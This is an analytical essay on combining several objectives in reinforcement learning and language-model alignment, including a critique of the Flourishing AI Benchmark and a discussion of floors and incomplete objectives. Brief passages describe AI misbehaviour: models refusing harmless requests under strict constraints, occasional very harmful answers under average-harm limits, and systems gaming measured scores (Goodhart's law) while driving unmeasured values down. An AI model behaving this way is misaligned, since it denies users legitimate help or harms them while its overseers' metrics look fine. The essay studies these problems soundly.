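| Lexical priority | No two rewards give genuinely different rankings, apart from exact opposites |
| Highest lowest score | One objective has the lowest score under every policy |
| Maximise one score subject to a floor on another | Every policy meets the floor, none exceeds it, or both rewards rank policies identically |
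| Count the floors met | No floor separates one policy from another |

The second theorem states that if two Markovian rewards rank all complete sequences of states and actions the same way by return, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markovian reward can therefore make the return equal to, for example, the logarithm of the return from another Markovian reward. Designers would normally use a transformation like that to express risk aversion, such as a preference for a guaranteed 5 over a 50 percent chance of 11.

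Both theorems apply only when one reward must reproduce a whole ranking. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that any deterministic policy that doesn't depend on history is the best one under some reward. But they argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. That is a good reason to require a whole ranking. The second theorem also covers sequences that may be impossible in a particular environment, and Skalse and Abate describe environments where excluding them makes other transformations possible.

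A designer can also add the running total for each objective to the state. The agent can then receive one reward at the end, equal to the geometric mean of the totals. Maximising that reward maximises the expected geometric mean, which favours balance in each life. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 paper with a general construction of this kind. Extra memory doesn't help with balance on average, because the coin-flip argument applies however much the agent remembers. A single reward can therefore express balance in each life, which usually matters more for well-being, but this requires a larger state, which makes learning harder.

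*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward, and gave efficient algorithms for finding one when it exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) extended this work to lists of rewards and gave conditions under which a list can pick out a chosen set of acceptable policies.

There is also a practical case for keeping a list of separate objectives. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that several objectives can restrain one another, so that a machine pursuing happiness would lose points for taking away people's autonomy. A reader objected that combining the objectives with a formula is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The reader still saw value in a list because it lets people inspect each score and change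 the formula while the agent is running. Smith and colleagues replied that their agents learn a separate value for each objective and combine them only when choosing an action. This supports the reader's two points, but the final choice still depends just as much on the formula.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Constrained learning maximises one reward while keeping another above a floor. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, because the algorithm searches for it:

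1. Start with a multiplier λ of zero and train the agent on the main reward plus λ times the protected reward.
2. Measure the average protected score.
3. Raise λ if that score is below the floor, and lower it, but never below zero, if the score is above.
4. Train again and repeat.

Suppose an agent divides ten free hours between work and friends, like the person in the earlier example. An hour of work adds 3 points to material security, and an hour with friends adds 2 points to relationships. The agent maximises material security, with a floor of 8 for relationships. The multiplier λ is again the number of points of material security that one point for relationships is worth. It starts at zero, and after each round it changes by a tenth of the gap between the relationships score and the floor, rising if the score is below the floor and falling if it is above. The agent works all ten hours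 in the first two rounds, so λ rises to 0.8 and then to 1.6. An hour with friends is now worth 3.2, compared with 3 for an hour of work, so the agent spends all ten hours with friends and scores 20 for relationships. That is 12 above the floor, so λ falls to 0.4 and the agent returns to work.

In the long run, the agent spends 40 percent of rounds with friends, so its relationships score averages exactly 8. It never chooses the plan with four hours with friends, so it meets the floor only on average. Smaller updates, or activities with diminishing returns, can make the process settle.

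Developers use the same idea for language models. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) describes Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness score while limiting expected harm. The multiplier on harm rises when harm exceeds the limit. Paunova recommends such methods for safety because they provide guarantees. However, the formula limits only average harm, so a model can comply and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. Paunova also warns that strict constraints can lead models to refuse harmless requests.

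### Rewards in strict order

Lexicographic learning puts the rewards in order of priority. A simple version trains the agent on the first reward until it stops improving, records the level reached, and then trains on the second reward while keeping the first near that level. The second stage is a form of constrained learning in which the minimum for the first reward is based on the result of the first stage.

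Another version applies the order each time the agent acts. Suppose the agent estimates the safety and performance values of its actions as (−20, 90) for rushing, (−1, 60) for walking and (0, 0) for waiting. If safety has strict priority, the agent waits. A *thresholded* version treats all safety values above a chosen level, such as −2, as equal. Walking and waiting then tie on safety, and the agent walks because walking has the higher performance value.

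The threshold is almost essential in practice because learned estimates contain errors and rarely tie exactly. Smith and colleagues suggest only two priority levels, with safety objectives first and performance objectives second. Objectives within a level can then compensate for one another, but performance can never make up for a loss of safety.

### Soft versions of the lowest score

An agent that maximises its lowest score ignores the others until a different score becomes the lowest. A soft version of this objective gives low scores more weight without ignoring the rest. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent could learn by following the gradient of any smooth function that combines its expected scores into one number. In effect, the agent trains on a weighted sum whose weights change as it learns. For example, if the objective is a sum of logarithms and relationships score 20 while health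 scores 80, relationships get four times the weight of health. The ratio shrinks as relationships improve.

In 2021, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested a version based on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains. Their most successful formula transforms the estimated value *x* of an action for each objective and adds up the results:

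f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A gain of 3 adds 1.4, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1, so another objective would need a gain of nearly 200 million to make up for the loss. If the designer halves both scales, a gain of 63 points on the original scale is enough. Under this formula, a large enough gain can always make up for a loss, but the choice of units determines whether such a gain is realistic.

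The researchers tested it in four small grid worlds, each with a performance reward and a safety reward. In two of them, an agent delivers bottles and may drop some on the way. Dropped bottles break in one world, and the agent can pick them up in the other. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its path without pushing it into a corner, where it would get stuck. In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut but should close the doors behind it. They compared it with a thresholded agent that put safety first. The table gives average scores during training at the original reward scales.

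| Environment | Loss-averse agent | Thresholded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | **5.57** | 2.55 |
| Unbreakable bottles | **27.44** | 26.40 |
| Sokoban | **11.06** | 10.91 |
| Doors | 4.31 | **4.51** |

The advantage was mainly faster learning with breakable bottles, and after 5,000 rounds of training the differences were very small. The researchers also multiplied one reward or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100. With breakable bottles, the loss-averse agent did better at seven of the nine settings, but when safety rewards were 100 times larger it scored −4.33, against −0.21 for the thresholded agent.

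No agent in the comparison used a weighted sum, so these results don't show that loss aversion works better than one. The score used to judge the agents was itself a weighted sum, in which a unit of safety was worth 10 to 50 units of performance. An agent trained directly on that sum would have been the obvious comparison.

Smith and colleagues also note that an agent with many objectives may do nothing, because almost any action makes something worse. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the loss-averse rule rejects an action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan remains.

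### Training language models on several rewards

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Developers who use separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness need a scalarisation to combine the scores into one reward.

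Paunova's survey covers 47 methods and lists weighted sums, strict priorities, rules that let safety override other goals, and weighted products, which punish any single failure heavily. Most of the methods it compares were tested on different benchmarks, so the survey doesn't establish its conclusion that multi-objective methods "consistently outperform" single-objective ones when goals conflict. In one of its clearest results, from Paunova's own work, a method that splits the reward into components raised accuracy on an instruction-following test from 41.2 to 73.8 percent, and the split itself accounted for 54 percent of the gain. The baseline was ordinary RLHF, so the result doesn't show whether a weighted sum of the same components would have done as well.

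*ParetoHqD*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Wang and colleagues, offers a more direct test. They trained Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on existing answers that reward models had scored for harmlessness and helpfulness. Like Chebyshev scalarisation, their method starts from an ideal point, which combines the best score found for each quality. It draws a line from that point in a direction that depends on the user's weights, then trains on the 100 high-scoring answers closest to the line. If both scales run from 0 to 100 and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, an answer on the line that falls 7 points short of the ideal on the first quality falls 3 points short on the second, which has the greater weight. A second round of training uses answers that the newly trained models generate.

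The researchers measured how often the output collapsed into repetition or a few words. They also measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that at least one of the trained models matches or beats. Hypervolume rises when the models improve or cover more of the Pareto front.

| Method | Collapsed answers | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on a weighted sum of rewards | 35.4% | 0.378 |
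| Averaging the parameters of separately trained models | 31.3% | 0.361 |
| Weighted sum of separate models' predictions | 49.7% | 0.355 |
| Preference training with weights (MODPO) | 14.0% | 0.507 |
| Reward scores written into the prompt | 41.9% | 0.633 |
| ParetoHqD | **7.0%** | **0.753** |

Gu and colleagues attribute the collapsed answers to weighted sums, which can give very different answers the same total and so teach a model conflicting patterns. Their follow-up test weakens this explanation, because most of the reduction in collapse seems to come from using a small set of good examples, however the rewards are combined to select them. When they trained for one round on 100 answers selected by weighted sum, 6.7 percent of outputs collapsed, compared with 6.1 percent for one round of their method. Training on a much larger set selected by weighted sum gave 35.7 percent.

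The advantage in covering the Pareto front held up better. In the follow-up test, the models trained on answers chosen by weighted sum covered less of the front. The researchers also built a dataset with a dent in its front, and the weighted sum selected no answers from the dent, as the geometry predicts. Because they constructed the dent, this doesn't show how often real training data have one. The hypervolume figures also favour their method somewhat, since they trained it for 11 sets of weights and two of the methods they compared it with, RLHF and MODPO, for only five.

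Each point on these fronts is an average over many test prompts. Gu and colleagues choose individual answers near the line, so their method may well balance the two qualities within each answer, but hypervolume calculated from averages can't confirm this. Reporting how often an answer falls below a minimum level on either quality would show whether the answers users get are balanced.

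## Scoring AI systems on human flourishing

Developers who train a language model to balance several qualities also need to test the result. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, is an attempt to do this for human well-being. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score 28 models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a technology company, directed the research, employs seven of the thirteen authors and publishes the results.

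### From 1,229 questions to one score

About 69 percent of the benchmark's 1,229 questions, such as one from a nutrition exam, have a fixed answer. The rest are open questions, such as "Is it better to pay off debt or save money?" Language models playing the role of experts rate the answers to the open questions.

Each dimension gets three component scores:

- *Objective*: the percentage of its fixed-answer questions that the model gets right.
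- *Subjective*: the average rating of the model's answers to its open questions.
- *Tangential*: the average rating of answers to other dimensions' open questions, counting only those that this dimension's judge finds relevant. If an answer about retirement savings suggests talking to family, for example, the relationships judge may rate it too.

Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of its three component scores, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. The overall score is therefore the 21st root of the product of all 21 component scores.

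The ratings come from a weighted sum over 25 yes-or-no questions that the judge goes through for each answer. For example, an answer gains 5 points for agreeing with at least three quarters of the dimension's principles and 2 for unusual compassion, and loses 100 for promoting harm. Negative totals count as zero, and the formula multiplies the others by 100 ÷ 32.5 to scale them up to 100. But the positive weights in the published list add up to only 30.25, so an answer that met every positive criterion and no negative one would score about 93. This may be why no model's average rating in any dimension is above 92. The maximum is also only slightly above 90, the level that Hilliard and colleagues treat as strong alignment.

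### What a weak dimension costs

The top model in 2025 was OpenAI's o3, which scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health. The ordinary mean of these scores is 73.4. The geometric mean is 71.6, less than two points lower, even though o3's faith score is about half its best score. The table shows the effect of lowering the faith score further while the others stay the same.

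| Faith score | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 73.4 | 71.6 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 67.4 | 41.9 |
| 0 | 67.3 | 0 |

The geometric mean penalizes a low score only mildly until the score gets close to zero. With seven dimensions, halving one score lowers the total by about 9 percent. At o3's scores, about two extra points for finances make up for losing one point for faith. This contradicts the claim in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) that, under this mean, strength in one dimension "cannot compensate for weakness in another".

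Using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean also makes little difference to how the models compare. It lowers all 28 scores by between one and three points, and the same three models rank highest under both. Every model was weak on faith in 2025, so the reductions were similar.

Hilliard and colleagues say the geometric mean heavily penalises a model that is actively harmful in any one dimension, but the benchmark averages over answers before it applies the geometric mean, which removes most of the penalty for a harmful answer. Suppose o3 gave harmful advice in a tenth of its answers to the open questions about relationships. Those answers would each score zero, lowering its average rating on these questions from 89 to about 80. If the other 20 components didn't change, its overall score would fall from 71.6 to 71.3. Judges for other dimensions might also give these answers zero,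 but they would be a small share of the answers those judges rate. Publishing the share of harmful answers separately would be much more informative.

### Should faith be a dimension?

The benchmark's other six dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. For his main list, he chose things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. He added financial stability in a second version because it helps sustain the rest. He treats religious community, like family, work and education, as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it.

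Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because the Barna Group found that people with an active connection to a church tend to flourish more in other parts of life. That finding, if correct, supports VanderWeele's view that religious community is a pathway to flourishing, in which case scoring faith separately risks counting the same benefit twice. Their better argument is that communion with God is often central to what religious people mean by flourishing. This is a good reason to score faith when the user is religious, but it only weakly supports giving faith a seventh of the weight for everybody.

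The judges' list of questions makes this more awkward, because an answer gains a point if it strongly encourages the user to make decisions in line with the dimension. This seems harmless for health, but for faith it may reward a chatbot for urging religion on someone who only wanted help with a budget.

Leaving out the faith dimension would raise o3's score from 71.6 to 78.0, though the top three models would stay in the same order. How the judges define each dimension can matter even more. Skytland and colleagues scored 20 models on the same questions using both general and Christian criteria. The average overall score was 78 under the general criteria and 61 under the Christian ones, and the average faith score fell from 79 to 48. In one of their examples, a person struggles to forgive a friend. Advice to keep a journal and see a therapist scores well under the general criteria but low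 under the Christian ones because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral obligation.

The ordinary and geometric means of the average dimension scores under the general criteria differ by only about a quarter of a point, so the choice of averaging formula affects the results less than the choice of criteria. Skytland and colleagues present their scores as measures of agreement with a particular tradition, not of correctness, and the 17-point drop makes sense only if the scores are read that way.

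Gloo also has a stake in these comparisons. In its December 2025 results, the only model that scored higher under the Christian criteria was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with Gloo's own guardrails. Gloo left its guardrails out of the next round of tests.

### The June 2026 results

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, covers 36 models. Four OpenAI models lead under the general criteria, with scores of 83 to 84. A panel of experts had found faults in the original questions, including too many fixed-answer questions about faith and character, so the report uses a revised set of only 807. o3 scored 72 on the original questions and 84 on the revised set, so the leading scores do not show a gain of about 12 points over o3.

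Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are the judges. Hilliard and colleagues note that research on whether judges favour models from their own family is mixed. Skytland and colleagues respond to concerns about bias by noting that the patterns held across several judge personas. But personas based on the same model share its biases, so judges from another company would be a better check.

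Gloo tested five models in both December and June. Two scored 4 points lower in June under the general criteria, and the other three didn't change. One of the two was GPT-5.1, whose overall score fell from 83 to 79 while its objective score for character fell from 83 to 37 percent. If the formula is still the 21st root of the components, that one fall would multiply the overall score by

(37 ÷ 83)^(1/21) = 0.962,

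which takes it from 83 to 79.9. A component score can therefore fall by more than half and cost the model about three points.

Gloo doesn't explain the fall. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name, or the software may have misread the model's answers. A change in the judges can't be the cause, because objective questions have an answer key. Chance is also unlikely, since the corresponding score in the Christian edition fell from 87 to 38 percent.

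The questions come from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Each describes two actions, and the model has to identify which of them are clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards in 2020. There are four possible answers, so random guessing should get about 25 percent right. In the 2025 tests, eleven of the 28 models scored below that, and GPT-4o mini scored 6 percent. Models that score this low can still write sensible moral advice, so the format of the questions is a more plausible explanation than a lack of moral knowledge. Gloo says it plans to improve this part of the test.

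The ratings of open answers are unstable too. GPT OSS 120B is an open-weight model, so its published parameters did not change between December and June. Yet in the Christian edition, the scores for several of its answers about faith rose from zero to the 70s and 80s. The faith judge also rated 39 percent of its answers on other topics as relevant, up from 24 percent. Gloo describes the June answers as warmer and more spiritual, but admits it can't control how the judge models change.

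A model's score can change when the judge counts different answers as relevant, even if the answers themselves stay the same. Suppose a judge finds 24 answers relevant and gives them an average rating of 60, then later counts 15 more as relevant and gives those an average of 30. The tangential score falls from 60 to 48.5. Hilliard and colleagues (2025) ran each model only once. Running the same test several times in one week, and having people rate a sample of the answers, would show how large a difference between two models has to be to be meaningful.

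### Return on Flourishing

Good advice may not make anyone's life better. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring what happens to people after an organisation introduces an AI system. Ruan and Teubner work at the Human Flourishing Program, and Bremen works at the consulting firm WTW. Their proposal, from August 2026, scores physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combines the scores in a weighted sum:

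F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆, with weights that add up to one.

*Return on Flourishing* is the change in F divided by the resources invested. For an AI system's objective, they suggest another weighted sum,

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement or some other output, and α and β are weights.

These formulas would allow a large enough gain in profit or one dimension to make up for any loss in another. The protection against this comes from five separate conditions, which an AI project should ordinarily meet before an organisation approves or expands it:

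1. The return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about cause.
5. The project does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

Their example is a hypothetical service company that introduces generative AI across about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, with late-adopting departments serving as a comparison group. Output rises by 15 percent, errors fall by 12 percent and the company makes money, but workers report less autonomy, financial security, contact with their team and meaning in their work. The project would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the five conditions the company has to redesign it, for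 example by guaranteeing jobs or retraining, giving workers a say in the new workflow and sharing the gains through pay.

The example doesn't include scores for the six dimensions, so the figures below are invented. They are based on the assumption that the AI improves physical and emotional well-being by taking over tiring paperwork.

| Dimension | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 55 | 70 | +15 |
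| Emotional | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Financial | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Relational | 62 | 52 | −10 |
| Spiritual | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Planetary | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With equal weights, F rises from 57.8 to 58.8, so the project meets condition 1. It fails condition 2 if the threshold for relational well-being is 55, but passes if every threshold is 50. Condition 4 is harder to meet. The gains add up to 30 points and the losses to 24, so the total is sure to rise only if no dimension gets more than 1.25 times the weight of another.

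A threshold of 50 would allow relational well-being to fall by ten points. Ruan and colleagues seem to want something stricter, since they say their hypothetical project wouldn't automatically pass if any dimension seriously deteriorated. An organisation that agrees could limit how far each score may fall, as well as setting a minimum for it.

Dividing by cost also favors a project that raises F by 1 point for $1 million over one that raises it by 10 points for $20 million, even though a company that can afford the second may do much more good with it. The ratio is useful for dividing a fixed budget among many small projects but misleading for choosing between two large ones.

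The proposal's biggest gap is that the formula for R contains none of the five conditions. Ruan and colleagues say that nobody should use Return on Flourishing as an autonomous objective that overrides rights or permits unacceptable harm, but they also want developers to embed flourishing directly in AI objectives and offer this formula for doing so. A developer who trained a system on R would have to add the thresholds as constraints. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also lacks calibrated weights and has not been tested in a field trial.

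### When the objective leaves something out

Any list of dimensions will miss something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising an incomplete objective can drive the omitted attributes to their minimum. The harm depends on what the system can do and how far those attributes can fall.

Their second theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push total value below any level you name, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every level of total value, the set of feasible states that reach it must be closed and bounded. The set is bounded if moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less value or uses more resources than the last.

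Maximising only some attributes lowers total value only if the others can fall far enough before reaching their minimum. In the recommender example, total value is the sum of four scores whose squares can't add up to more than 100. If the system starts with 1 for revenue, 3 for engagement quality, 3 for content diversity and 9 for community well-being, the total is 16. Maximising only revenue and quality reduces the other two scores to zero and lowers the total to 14.1. But if the system starts with 10 for revenue and zero for everything else, the same objective raises the total from 10 to 14.1, because the omitted scores are already at their minimum.

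Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a remedy. At regular intervals, a person identifies the attribute where a small increase would add the most value per unit of resources, and the one where it would add the least. The system then optimises only those two attributes and holds the rest constant. In this example, they are always the attributes with the lowest and highest scores, respectively.

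| Round | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Community | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 1: revenue and community | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 2: revenue and quality | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| 3: diversity and community | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The system reaches the best possible total even though its objective never includes more than two attributes. But someone has to know all four scores to choose the pair, and the system has to leave the other two attributes alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that leaving attributes alone is difficult when the list of them is long and partly unknown. If the system can waste resources and its overseers can't predict how it will behave, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off at once.

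Later work extends the problem to objectives that respond to every attribute people value, which can still be catastrophic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the problem to research on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. It also points to economic models in which employers can't fully observe their workers, and rewarding what is measurable can draw effort away from what the employers want.

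### Can a floor protect what nobody measures well?

A floor can't directly protect a dimension that nobody measures, because there is no number to compare with the floor. A designer can sometimes set a floor on something related that can be measured. For example, a company that can't measure friendship at work could still require its new AI system to leave each team a certain number of hours together. This is crude, since people can spend those hours in silence, but it prevents a system that maximises output from cutting the hours below the floor.

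When measured scores contain random errors, a floor becomes less safe as an optimiser searches more plans. Suppose the floor is 50 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. A plan with a true score of 45 then has a 16 percent chance of appearing to meet the floor. If an optimiser searches 20 such plans with independent errors, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will appear to pass. Raising the required measured score to 58 cuts that chance to about 9 percent, but it also rules out some plans that truly meet the floor.

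A margin is less useful when the error is always in the same direction. Ruan and colleagues point out that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while they spend fewer hours with loved ones and have fewer people to call when ill. If an AI companion keeps the reported score above the floor, the person may lose their friendships without the floor ever taking effect. It can also be unclear whether a rise in an indicator is good or bad, since more people using support services may mean that more people are struggling or that help is easier to get. A second indicator with different weaknesses, such as time spent with friends, would catch some of these cases.

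A rule that reacts strongly to low scores, such as a floor, protects people better when the scores are right but does more damage when a measurement suddenly goes wrong. If a regulator had required at least 40 percent on the objective character questions, GPT-5.1 would have passed in December and failed in June, and nobody could have said whether the model or the test had changed. With the geometric mean, the same fall lowered the combined score by only about three points.

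A measure used to enforce a minimum level only has to be accurate near the threshold, so it can be rougher than one that a system maximises. A loneliness questionnaire, for example, may separate isolated people from everyone else quite well but be useless for telling a good social life from a wonderful one. A system that maximises the score will push it into the range where it is least informative. For a dimension like relationships, it seems better to use a rough measure to enforce a minimum level, with a generous margin, and to have people check separately that those who pass are not lonely.
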